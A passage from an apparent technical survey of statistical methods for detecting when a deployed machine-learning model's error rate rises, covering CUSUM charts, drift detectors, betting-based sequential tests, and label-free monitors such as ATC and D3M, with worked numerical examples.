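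All the delays are averages, and single runs vary widely around them. Xie and colleagues simulated normal data whose mean shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, their CUSUM alarmed 60 observations after the change, although the average delay at that threshold is well over 200. With a threshold of 1, it would have given a false alarm at observation 112.

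The table also shows a conflict with the tolerance from the previous section. If the operator tolerates a rise of five points, a shift to 12% or 15% is benign, yet the chart will alarm within 2,000 cases on average. One remedy is to set $p_0$ to the limit, 15%, and keep $p_1$ at 20%. The average run length is then at least 10,000 for every error rate up to 15%, since fewer errors can only lower the sum. However, detecting a rise to 20% takes longer, about 390 cases instead of 110.

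### Small changes and slow drift

A chart needs a value for $p_1$ before anyone knows how large the shift will be. With the scores for 10% against 20%, the average change in the sum per case at an actual error rate $p$ is

$$0.693\,p - 0.118\,(1-p)$$

The sum's expected change is zero at an error rate of about 14.5%. Above that rate, the sum drifts upward until the chart eventually raises an alarm. Below it, the sum drifts back toward zero, and the chart raises an alarm only if enough errors happen to cluster together.

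At an average run length of 10,000 cases, chance clusters of errors are frequent enough to limit the chart's delay at error rates below 14.5%. The chart tuned to 20% takes 1,700 cases on average to alarm at a 12% error rate, compared with 1,100 for one tuned to 12%. Raising the average run length to a million cases to reduce false alarms increases the first chart's delay from about 110 to about 215 cases at a 20% error rate, but from 1,700 to about 23,000 at 12%. The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length at error rates above 14.5%, but with a power of the run length below that, roughly the square root at 12%. An operator who wants both rare false alarms and sensitivity to small shifts should therefore tune the chart to a small shift and accept somewhat slower detection of large ones.

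A chart can also miss a large change if it is tuned to a different kind of change. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals, but left airplanes and birds out of the training data. They then monitored whether the predicted probabilities still matched the true labels. The first 3,500 pictures included no airplanes or birds, but after that they made up half of the stream. The chart, which had a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per picture, raised an alarm 33 pictures after the change. They tried four versions of the chart, each tuned to a different way in which probabilities can go wrong, and only two detected the change.

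One way to detect shifts of unknown size and direction is to run several charts at once, each tuned to a different shift. Their false alarms add up, so each chart needs a higher threshold, but the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of charts, which adds little delay. Xie and colleagues describe two more systematic methods. One uses the post-change distribution that best fits the recent data, and the other averages over many candidates. In general, neither can update its statistic from the previous value alone, so both need more computation and memory.

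Gradual drift combines the two difficulties, because the shift is small at first and its size keeps changing. The logarithmic rule still gives a rough answer if we add up the divergence at each successive error rate until the total reaches $\log\gamma$. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% by one point every 100 cases. A chart tuned to exactly that slope would reach the required total of 9.21 after about 830 cases, when the error rate is about 18%. If the rate instead rises by one point every 1,000 cases, detection takes about 3,800 cases, but the error rate is still below 14% by then. The slower drift takes between four and five times as long to detect, but causes only about twice as many extra errors before the alarm, roughly 70 compared with 35.

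Nobody knows the slope of the drift in advance. With the chart that tests a 10% error rate against 20% and a threshold of 9.21, the slower drift reaches the turning point of 14.5% only after about 4,500 cases. On its average path, the sum then needs another 1,500 cases to reach the threshold, by which time there have been about 180 extra errors. A chance cluster of errors will usually set off the alarm sooner, but relying on that is poor design.

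Slow drift is much harder to detect when a chart compares the error rate with a running average instead of a fixed baseline. Franck and colleagues note that quality control uses a fixed baseline, while the drift-detection literature mostly uses the average of all observations so far, including the current one. If the drift is steady and begins when monitoring does, that average rises half as fast as the error rate, so the chart registers only half the deterioration. For a deployed model, a fixed baseline is safer unless there is good reason to think the acceptable error rate has changed.

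Slow drift also makes it less clear what counts as a false alarm. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, give the example of a car engine that becomes noisy, gradually loses power and finally seizes an hour later. If the change is defined as the moment the engine seizes, an alarm five minutes earlier is false by the usual definition, but still useful to the driver. Cooper and Meyn penalize an early alarm by how early it comes. This suits a model whose error rate is rising slowly toward its limit, since an alarm at 14.8% should carry little penalty when the limit is 15%.

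### Which assumptions a learned system breaks

The least realistic assumption is that both distributions are known, but how much this matters depends on the signal. When the signal is whether each answer is right or wrong, each distribution is described by a single number, the error rate. The operator can choose $p_1$ from the tolerance and only has to estimate $p_0$, but an estimate from 1,000 labeled cases has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the chart assumes 10% and the true baseline is 11%, the average run length falls from 10,000 to about 3,800 cases. If the true baseline is 9%, it rises to about 31,000, and the chart detects real shifts more slowly.

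*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested larger mistakes of this kind. In one example, the true rate moves from 0.3 to 0.6, while the CUSUM assumes a move from 0.4 to 0.7. With errors of this size, the CUSUM did substantially worse than a method that assumes neither rate, at every combination of rates tested. This shows that the CUSUM quickly loses its optimality when its inputs are wrong, but it doesn't rule out using the CUSUM when the error rate is well measured.

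For proxies such as confidence scores or internal features, the operator would need the full shape of both distributions, often in many dimensions. But a chart can still work with a score that isn't the true log-likelihood ratio. Cooper and Meyn require only that the average score be negative before the change and positive after it, along with some technical conditions. If the average is already positive before the change, the threshold must be very large to prevent constant false alarms, as *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) points out. If it is still negative afterward, the delay becomes very long. The operator can check the first condition on reference data, but the second depends on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

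A score with the right signs can still be slow to detect a change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treated the first made-up word in a language model's answer as a change point and measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) passed before a detector alarmed. The detectors used 33 features per token. The logarithmic rule, applied to an estimate of the divergence in those features, gave a delay of 1.3 tokens at an average run length of 100. The best detector, a CUSUM run on a neural network's scores, took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the onsets. A CUSUM that assumed the features were normally distributed took about 41 tokens.

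Itkin's analysis explains much of the gap. For any score with the right signs, the rule still holds if $D$ is replaced by the evidence the score extracts per token, which is never more than $D$. The network's score extracted 0.78 units out of an estimated 3.5, which raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arose because successive scores were strongly correlated and alarms came before the correlation had died away, a case the formula doesn't cover. Recalibrating the network's confidence could not shorten the delay, because multiplying every score by a constant changes the threshold by the same factor. The delay formula is therefore best read as a limit on what a monitor could achieve with perfect knowledge. With a learned score, the operator should measure the delay on real examples of failure.

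The other assumptions also fail, though not in every case. Clustered cases break independence and can cause far more false alarms than a chart is designed to produce. The assumption of a single, permanent change fits a faulty software update or a new scanner, but not a trend or an intermittent fault. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of object would probably appear only occasionally in practice, which would delay their alarm. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, expects streams from language models to break both assumptions at once, because each score can depend on the conversation so far and behavior may keep changing after the first shift.

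More data only partly solves the problem of unknown distributions. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) considers methods that learn the baseline from the monitored stream. Such a method needs enough cases from before the change to estimate the old behavior with an error smaller than the shift. Like the martingales in the previous section, it cannot detect a shift that happened before monitoring began. Earlier shifts can be detected only with separate reference data or a fixed limit on the error rate.

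## Sequential tests when the distributions are unknown

Suppose a hospital tests its model's error rate every morning with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, using the previous day's cases. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. If the hospital instead tests all the cases so far, this chance grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. It still approaches 100% over time, because the running average will eventually stray from the true rate by more than any fixed multiple of its standard error.

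Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem on simulated streams of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound on the mean, which should be too high 10% of the time. When they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, the error rate was as intended. When they recomputed it as new cases arrived, up to 1,000 of them, the share of streams with at least one false alarm quickly rose above 10%. A normal approximation puts that share at nearly half by the thousandth case if checking begins at the 20th.

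Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the obvious remedy of dividing the 10% among the checks, with a check every 25 cases. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the bound stays at least 11 points or so below the running average, however much data arrives. Making the allowance inversely proportional to the square of the check's number works better, but the margin after 1,000 cases is about six points, compared with two for a single test. Both corrections make the margin wider than necessary because they don't account for how much data the checks share.

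### DDM and ADWIN

DDM, which compares a classifier's error rate with its best past value, is a repeated test of this kind. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* explains the rationale, which comes from learning theory. If the distribution is stable, a classifier's error rate should fall as it learns from more data, so a significant rise suggests drift. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) associates DDM's warning level with 95% confidence and its drift level with 99%. These percentages describe a single comparison, but DDM makes a new one after every case, always against the best past value, which may be low partly by chance, so the percentages don't limit false alarms over time.

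The problem is clearest with accurate classifiers. Suppose DDM starts checking after 30 cases and the classifier errs on 1% of cases. In 74% of streams, the first 30 answers are all correct, so $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ are both zero and DDM signals drift at the next error. DDM is still useful where a false alarm does little harm. According to *Learning under Concept Drift*, at the warning level DDM only starts training a replacement, while the old classifier stays in use.

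ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent errors and adjusts its length automatically. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, in many different ways, and compares their error rates. If the gap is too large for any split, it signals a change and drops old cases from the window. With $n_0$ older cases, $n_1$ newer ones and $n$ in total, the largest gap it accepts is

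$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\log\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

If the error rate is constant and cases are independent, the probability that ADWIN raises a false alarm at any given case is at most $\delta$. The probability of any false alarm in the first $m$ cases is therefore at most $m\delta$, which has the same form as Cao's guarantee for a finite window. DDM has no comparable guarantee. ADWIN's guarantee doesn't cover benign changes in the error rate, and ADWIN also signals when the classifier improves.

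The guarantee also slows detection. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality and, as *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out, assumes the worst case for the standard deviation, which for errors is a rate of 50%. With $\delta$ at 1 in 10,000 and a record of 10,000 cases at 10% error, the test needs about 1,100 cases to detect a rise to 20%, compared with 110 for the CUSUM in the previous section. Bifet and Gavaldà also offered a version that uses the measured variance, which reacts sooner when errors are rare.

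### Comparing risks with confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a running interval that contains the true value at all times at once with a stated probability, so an operator can check it after every case without inflating the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas use one to test whether the risk has risen by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$:

1. Choose a total false-alarm probability $\delta$ and give half of it to each of the two bounds below.
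2. Compute an upper bound $U_S$ on the source risk from labeled reference data.
3. After each labeled case in use, update a lower bound $L_t$ on the target risk, taken from a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t > U_S + \varepsilon$.

If both bounds hold, an alarm means that the risk has risen by more than $\varepsilon$. A false alarm can therefore occur only if at least one bound fails, which has probability at most $\delta$. This guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but the two distributions can have any shape.

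The choice of bounds has a large effect on the delay. With 1,000 reference cases and a 2.5% chance of failure, Hoeffding's inequality puts $U_S$ about 4.3 percentage points above the measured error rate, however rarely the model errs. The allowance of about 2.5 points mentioned earlier came from bounds that adapt to the variance. For the target risk, their tightest bound on small samples came from the betting method described below, which assumes a constant risk. For data that keep drifting, they used an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence instead.

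The simulation had two overlapping classes. Class 1 made up 25% of the source data, giving the classifier a calculated error rate of 12.7%. The error rate rises with the share of class 1, and the increase exceeds a five-point tolerance when that share passes about 44%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried 20 shares from 10% to 90%, with up to 2,000 cases each and 250 repetitions. The test needed fewer cases to detect more harmful shifts, and the betting bounds detected harmful shifts most often.

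In a second version, the share of class 1 rose by ten points every 200 cases, from 25% to 85%. The test consistently detected the drift, but using the running risk delayed detection. The current error rate passed the limit at the 401st case, while the running risk passed it only after about 945 cases.

Shekhar and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect changes without separate reference data. They build one sequence forward from the first case and another backward from the latest, and raise an alarm when the two intervals no longer overlap. If each sequence fails with probability $\alpha$, the average run length before a false alarm is at least $1/(2\alpha)$. A forward sequence alone would keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below $\alpha$, but old cases would dilute the new ones, and the detection delay would grow roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

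### Betting on the next error

A simpler way to accumulate evidence is to imagine someone betting against the claim that the model's risk is below a limit $r$. The bettor starts with $1, chooses a stake $\lambda_i$ before each case and then learns the loss $z_i$, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. After $t$ cases, the bettor's wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - r)\right)$$

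The stake must be at least zero and less than $1/r$, so the wealth cannot become negative. With a limit of 10% and a stake of 1.11, an error doubles the wealth and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.89. If the model errs exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is $0.10 \times 2 + 0.90 \times 0.89$, or 1, so the game is fair. If the model errs less often, the bettor loses on average.

In the 12 answers charted in the previous section, the first is correct and leaves the bettor with $0.89. The second is an error, which raises the bettor's wealth to $1.78. The next three are correct and reduce it to $1.25, and then two errors raise it to $4.99. The wealth is $15.78 after the 11th answer, and an error on the 12th raises it to $31.57.

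If the risk stays within the limit, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, by Ville's inequality. With $\delta$ at 5%, the alarm comes when the wealth reaches $20, which happens at the 12th answer. The wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the operator stops.

The multipliers 2 and 0.89 are the same likelihood ratios that the CUSUM used to compare error rates of 10% and 20%, but the bet needs weaker assumptions. The CUSUM's run length calculation assumed independent cases with an error rate of exactly 10%. The bet requires only that the probability of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 10%. The error rate can vary below that limit, and earlier cases can affect later ones.

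The bettor can also learn the stake from past cases. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\hat\mu - r}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - r)^2}$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the losses so far. The stake is zero when $\hat\mu$ is below the limit and is capped at $1/(2r)$. With a limit of 10% and a measured error rate of 20%, the formula gives a stake of 0.59. The ideal stake would be 1.11, but the logarithm of the wealth still grows about 82% as fast.

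Timans and colleagues tested this on satellite images of land use, training a classifier on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection and monitoring it on the last five. The risk was how often the classifier's set of candidate labels left out the correct one. It fell slightly in the second year of monitoring, then rose steeply. The betting test had the shortest delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the running average with the limit raised the alarm too early for some settings.

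They also ran a separate bet for each possible value of the model's decision threshold. The results can show the operator whether moving the threshold would be enough or whether the model needs replacing. But the guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't hold for an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

### Restarting the bet

A single bet reacts slowly after a long period with few errors. With a fixed stake of 1.11 and a true error rate of 10%, the bettor loses so much over 1,000 cases that recovering it after the error rate rises to 20% takes about 830 extra cases. The learned stake avoids most of these losses, but it stays at zero until the running average passes the limit, which a long period with few errors can delay by thousands of cases. Timans and colleagues therefore calculate the stake from a sliding window of recent cases,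 so it reacts faster but is more affected by random variation.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem by starting a new bet at every case. Their e-detector is the sum or the maximum of these bets' wealth. The sum follows the Shiryaev–Roberts rule from the previous section, with the bet's multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio, and the maximum corresponds to the CUSUM. Raising an alarm when the e-detector reaches $10,000 again guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 cases, but now for any stream whose risk stays within the limit.

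Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins between 2010 and 2018. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that the average margin before the change was at most −1. The e-detector, set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games (more than ten seasons) before a false alarm, signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. A classical chart would have needed a model of the scores, whose mean and variance differed from season to season.

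### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, test a different claim by betting against it. The claim is that the data are exchangeable, meaning equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable. The method scores how unusual each case is, for example by the size of the model's error. It then computes a p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

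A bettor can profit only if the p-values are not spread evenly. In *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a bet on low values multiplies the wealth by $1 - (p - 0.5)$, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and one of 0.90 by 0.60. Raising an alarm only when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Reaching that level takes at least 12 cases.

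"False alarm" here means an alarm on exchangeable data, so the guarantee doesn't cover benign shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that these martingales flag harmless changes and can miss harmful ones. In one simulation, they gave the martingales 100 normal cases and then a sudden shift that increased the error rate from 12.7% to 26%. Only a small fraction of 50 runs raised an alarm. They also warn that the evidence of a shift can shrink as shifted data accumulate. More reference data should help with missed shifts, since 100 cases are a small sample for computing p-values, but a test of exchangeability still couldn't distinguish harm from improvement.

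A harmless change may still deserve an alarm. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, give the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but works until it falls out. A performance monitor would react only after the failure. Their detector trains a network to guess which of two samples is newer, and bets on the guesses. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance. In tests on a simulated taxiing aircraft and a free-flying space robot, the detector warned before each failure. Alarms for harmless changes make sense when they lead to an inspection, but much less when they take a working model out of use.

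WATCH is designed to make alarms more selective. It runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors. When the first detects a change in the inputs, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses it to give more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If the new errors are consistent with those on the weighted reference cases, the second martingale stays low. It raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or if the new inputs are too unlike anything in the reference data. Alarms from both suggest an extreme covariate shift, while an alarm from the second alone suggests concept drift.

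On photographs with brightness corruption, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm at the mildest level, where more than half of the images were still clean. WATCH raised no alarm at that level or at a medium level, where 40% were clean, but it did at the most severe level, where 30% were clean. On US medical spending data, WATCH also raised no alarm for a benign shift that set off the ordinary martingale.

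Prinster and colleagues then compared their method's detection delays after harmful concept drift with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests at zero tolerance. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm. The single tests have a 1% probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarted tests have an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, single test | Risk test, single | WATCH, restarted | Risk test, restarted |
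|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast in the single tests, but restarting the risk test removes most of that advantage on two of the three datasets. But the restarted test needs far more computation, and running it in batches of 50 to save time raises its delays to 197–289 cases.

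WATCH only partly answers the objection, because it still doesn't test whether the risk has passed a limit. Suppose a hospital starts to receive more elderly patients, for whom its model has always been less accurate. The error rate goes up, but if the reference data include enough elderly patients, WATCH can account for the extra errors by reweighting and raise no alarm. It widens the model's prediction intervals instead, which helps only if somebody uses them. WATCH can also raise an alarm when a change in the relation between inputs and labels makes the model more accurate.

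WATCH's false-alarm guarantee also assumes the weights are exactly right. If the classifier that estimates them is poor, WATCH may raise an alarm that is correct by its own definition but of no use to the hospital. An operator with labels and a clear limit on the risk should therefore bet on the errors directly, and use WATCH mainly to identify the kind of shift.

### The cost in delay

For a stream of right and wrong answers with a fixed limit, dropping the distributional assumptions adds little delay if the test uses the Shiryaev–Roberts form. When cases aren't assumed to be independent with a constant error rate, Shin and colleagues see no reasonable alternative to raising the alarm at $10,000 for an average run length of 10,000. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, that threshold lengthens the CUSUM's delay from about 110 cases to about 190. The Shiryaev–Roberts form, which they recommend,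 takes only about 130 cases with the same threshold.

Not knowing the new error rate adds more delay. Shin and colleagues handle this by averaging e-detectors with different stakes, which gives another valid e-detector. If the operator knows only that the new rate will be between 15% and 40%, the main term in the paper's upper bound on the delay grows by about half.

The tolerance and the uncertainty in the baseline can delay detection the most. One shift in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation raises the error rate from 12.7% to 26%. With a 2.5% false-alarm probability for the target bound, a bettor who knew both rates and tolerated no increase would need about 60 cases to detect it. A tolerance of five percentage points raises this to about 170, and the 2.5-point allowance for error in the baseline raises it to about 380. Learning the right stake takes more cases. Before deployment, the operator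 can reduce the delay due to the baseline by labeling more reference cases. Using 4,000 instead of 1,000 would halve the allowance and bring the 380 cases down to about 250.

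## Monitoring with few labels or none

The tests in the last two sections need a label for each case soon after the model has answered it, which is impossible in many deployments. If labels come late, as in breast screening, the monitor has to rely on proxies. If they are only expensive, as when a specialist has to review each image, the operator can buy a few and has to decide which cases to label.

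The methods below are ordered roughly from the strongest assumptions to the weakest. No label-free method can work under all shifts, as the next section explains, so each one needs some assumption about the shift. That assumption deserves as much attention as the method's test results.

### Confidence in place of accuracy

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, and the simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average these confidences. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, for example. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods do not reliably keep models calibrated under distribution shift.

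Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't need the confidences to be correct as probabilities. On labeled reference data, the operator finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of cases with a lower confidence score $s$ equals the error rate. In use, the share of cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate:

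$$P_S\left(s(x) < t\right) = R_S(f), \qquad \hat{R}_T(f) = P_T\left(s(x) < t\right)$$

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of the reference cases wrong, and 10% of all reference cases have a confidence below 0.62. If 17% of this month's cases fall below 0.62, ATC estimates an error rate of 17%. Some answers below the threshold will be right and some above it will be wrong. ATC assumes that these two groups remain equal in size after the shift.

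Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. On separately collected versions of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained new subpopulations, such as dog breeds missing from the training data of a classifier that recognizes dogs. The average error of the estimate rose from 4.2 points with familiar subpopulations to 11.4 with new ones for a set of living things, and from 10.3 to 18.3 for a set of objects. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points is of little use to an operator who tolerates a five-point rise in the error rate.

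A simple model in the same paper shows when the threshold remains valid. The classifier relies on a genuine cue and on a misleading one that tends to accompany the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. ATC still estimates the accuracy correctly if the misleading cue becomes more or less reliable, but overestimates it if the strongest examples of the genuine cue disappear. Without labels, the operator can't tell which has happened.

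Later work has mostly changed the score. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy from logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) treats each class separately. In one of its tests on heart images, this cut ATC's average estimation error from 18.8 to 4.5 points with one confidence score, but only from 3.2 to 3.1 with the usual one. Both methods still require an assumption about the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that estimates can be inaccurate when two sources of shift occur together and the method represents only one of them.

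An operator can turn ATC into a monitor by scoring each case as 1 if its confidence falls below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and charting the scores with a CUSUM or a confidence sequence. The false-alarm guarantee covers the share of cases below the threshold, and it applies to the error rate only as long as that share still matches the error rate.

### A second model that predicts errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case. These predictions replace the true errors in Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. Predicting the errors can be easier than the original task because a model often does well overall but badly on a particular subgroup, and recognizing that subgroup is easier than getting its answers right.

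The error estimator is still weak. In experiments on four tabular datasets, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors. Tracking the average predicted error therefore works poorly, and Amoukou and colleagues use the predictions only to separate high errors from low ones:

1. Train the error estimator on half of a labeled calibration set.
2. On the other half, choose one cutoff that defines a high true error and another above which the estimator flags a case. Among the pairs of cutoffs with less than 20% wrong flags, take the pair that catches the most high-error cases.
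3. In use, compute the share of flagged cases and subtract the share of all reference cases that the estimator flagged wrongly. A confidence sequence turns the result into a lower bound on the share of high-error cases.
4. Raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the reference share of high-error cases by more than the tolerance.

Suppose 10% of reference cases have high errors, and the estimator flags 9% of all reference cases (7.2% correctly and 1.8% wrongly). Ignoring sampling error, if it flags 15% of cases in use, at least 13.2% (15% minus 1.8%) should have high errors, which is above the original 10%. If it flags 11%, the lower bound is 9.2%, so the test raises no alarm even though the share of flagged cases has risen by over a fifth.

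Amoukou and colleagues also tried comparing the 9.2% with the 7.2% of reference cases that the estimator flagged correctly. This version detects smaller rises, and they used it for their main results. However, it tests only whether the errors that the estimator can recognize have become more common. If the model makes more of these errors and equally fewer of another kind, the alarm will go off even though the total hasn't changed.

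Both versions assume that the share of all cases that are wrongly flagged is no higher in use than in the reference data. A benign shift can violate this assumption. Suppose a clinic receives more patients of a type that the estimator often flags but the model predicts well, and wrong flags rise from 1.8% to 8% of cases. The test would count the extra 6.2 percentage points as errors. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, but an operator without labels can't check whether that holds after a new shift.

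On thousands of artificial shifts in the four tabular datasets, the flag-based test detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. In a harder test on US census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate income classifier for each state on data from 2014, then applied it to the other states and to data up to 2018. The flag-based test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

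Any rise in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small. Even so, an alarm from this monitor is much stronger evidence than the lack of one.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Many models usually fit a training set about equally well. If they all agree on a new case, the training data more or less determine the answer, but if they disagree, the deployed model's answer depends partly on chance. More disagreement than usual is therefore a sign that the deployed model is working outside what it learned.

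Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor on this idea, called D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring). It has three stages:

1. Train. The last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model answers with the average over this distribution. Random draws from it serve as the alternative models.
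2. Calibrate. The monitor takes a random sample of, say, 50 held-out reference cases and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers to them. It records the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the deployed model. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the maximum disagreement normally varies.
3. Deploy. The monitor computes the same maximum for 50 new cases and raises an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the reference values.

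The monitor needs no labels for calibration or deployment. Once running, it doesn't need the training data either, which helps in a hospital that can't keep the original patient records. An earlier method, Detectron, also measures disagreement, but it has to train new models on each batch of incoming data.

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph node tissue images, some of which show cancer. The model was trained on images from three hospitals and performed worse on images from another hospital, where staining and scanning differed. The table gives the share of tests in which D3M detected this harmful shift, along with results for heart disease records from new hospitals and for a new collection of small photographs.

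| Cases per test | Camelyon17 | Heart disease | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 38% | 40% |
| 20 | 93% | 25% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 69% | 74% |
| 100 | 100% | 93% | 91% |
| 200 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

With 50 cases or fewer, Detectron did slightly better than D3M on most of these tests. Black box shift detection, which compares only the model's outputs on the original and new data, detected the Camelyon17 shift 16% of the time with 10 cases and 87% with 50.

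These figures come from ten runs with false positive rates below 10% on unshifted data. Nguyen and colleagues discarded runs that exceeded that rate and continued until they had ten that didn't. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the deterioration. A hospital monitoring for an unknown shift can apply the same false-positive check, but it has no examples of the shift to tune the settings on.

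To test whether D3M avoids raising alarms on benign shifts, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model trained on patients admitted up to mid-2017 predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, and it lost little or no accuracy in the following years. D3M, now set to a 5% false positive rate, raised few alarms, and fewer than the other methods.

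In another test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then received a growing proportion of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift. All the other methods detected it too, including those that only compare inputs, so this test does little to show whether D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

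An alarm from D3M means that equally good models disagree more than they used to. The error rate may not have risen, because the deployed model may be the one that is right. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the correct labels for given inputs haven't changed, a rise in the error rate implies that some equally good model disagrees with the deployed one more than before. They prove the converse only when the rise in disagreement is at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions, defined as the largest difference in the probability of any set of inputs. But the cases on which two models disagree are themselves a set of inputs, so the rise can't exceed the distance itself. The converse therefore never applies to a real shift, and an alarm from D3M is best treated as a reason to obtain some labels.

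D3M can also miss harmful shifts. If the deployed model is poorly trained, the alternative models may already disagree with it so much on the reference data that a shift doesn't increase the maximum disagreement. In that case, the detection rate falls to about the false positive rate.

False alarms also accumulate with repeated testing. With a 10% false positive rate and batches of 50, D3M would raise a false alarm about every 500 cases. To average 10,000 cases between false alarms, it would need a rate of 0.5% per batch, and the detection rates above don't apply at that setting.

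### Correcting synthetic labels with real ones

If the operator can get even a few labels, a monitor can use them to correct a proxy. In the prediction-powered risk monitoring that Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, another model supplies synthetic labels for many cases. A small number of real labels then show how far the synthetic ones are off. With $N$ unlabeled cases $\tilde{x}_j$ and $n$ labeled cases $x_i$, the estimated risk is

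$$\hat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\left(f(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j\right) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right) - \eta\,\ell\left(f(x_i), \tilde{y}_i\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is a real label, $\tilde{y}$ is a synthetic label, and $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. At $\eta = 0$, the estimate uses only real labels.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 unlabeled cases and 50 labeled ones. According to the synthetic labels, the deployed model errs on 12% of the unlabeled cases. On the 50 labeled cases, the real labels show nine errors (18%) and the synthetic labels show seven (14%). With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is

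$$12\% + (18\% - 14\%) = 16\%$$

The synthetic labels missed four points of error on the labeled cases, so the estimate adds four points. The result can also be read as subtracting two points from 18%, because the labeled cases happened to be two points harder than the rest.

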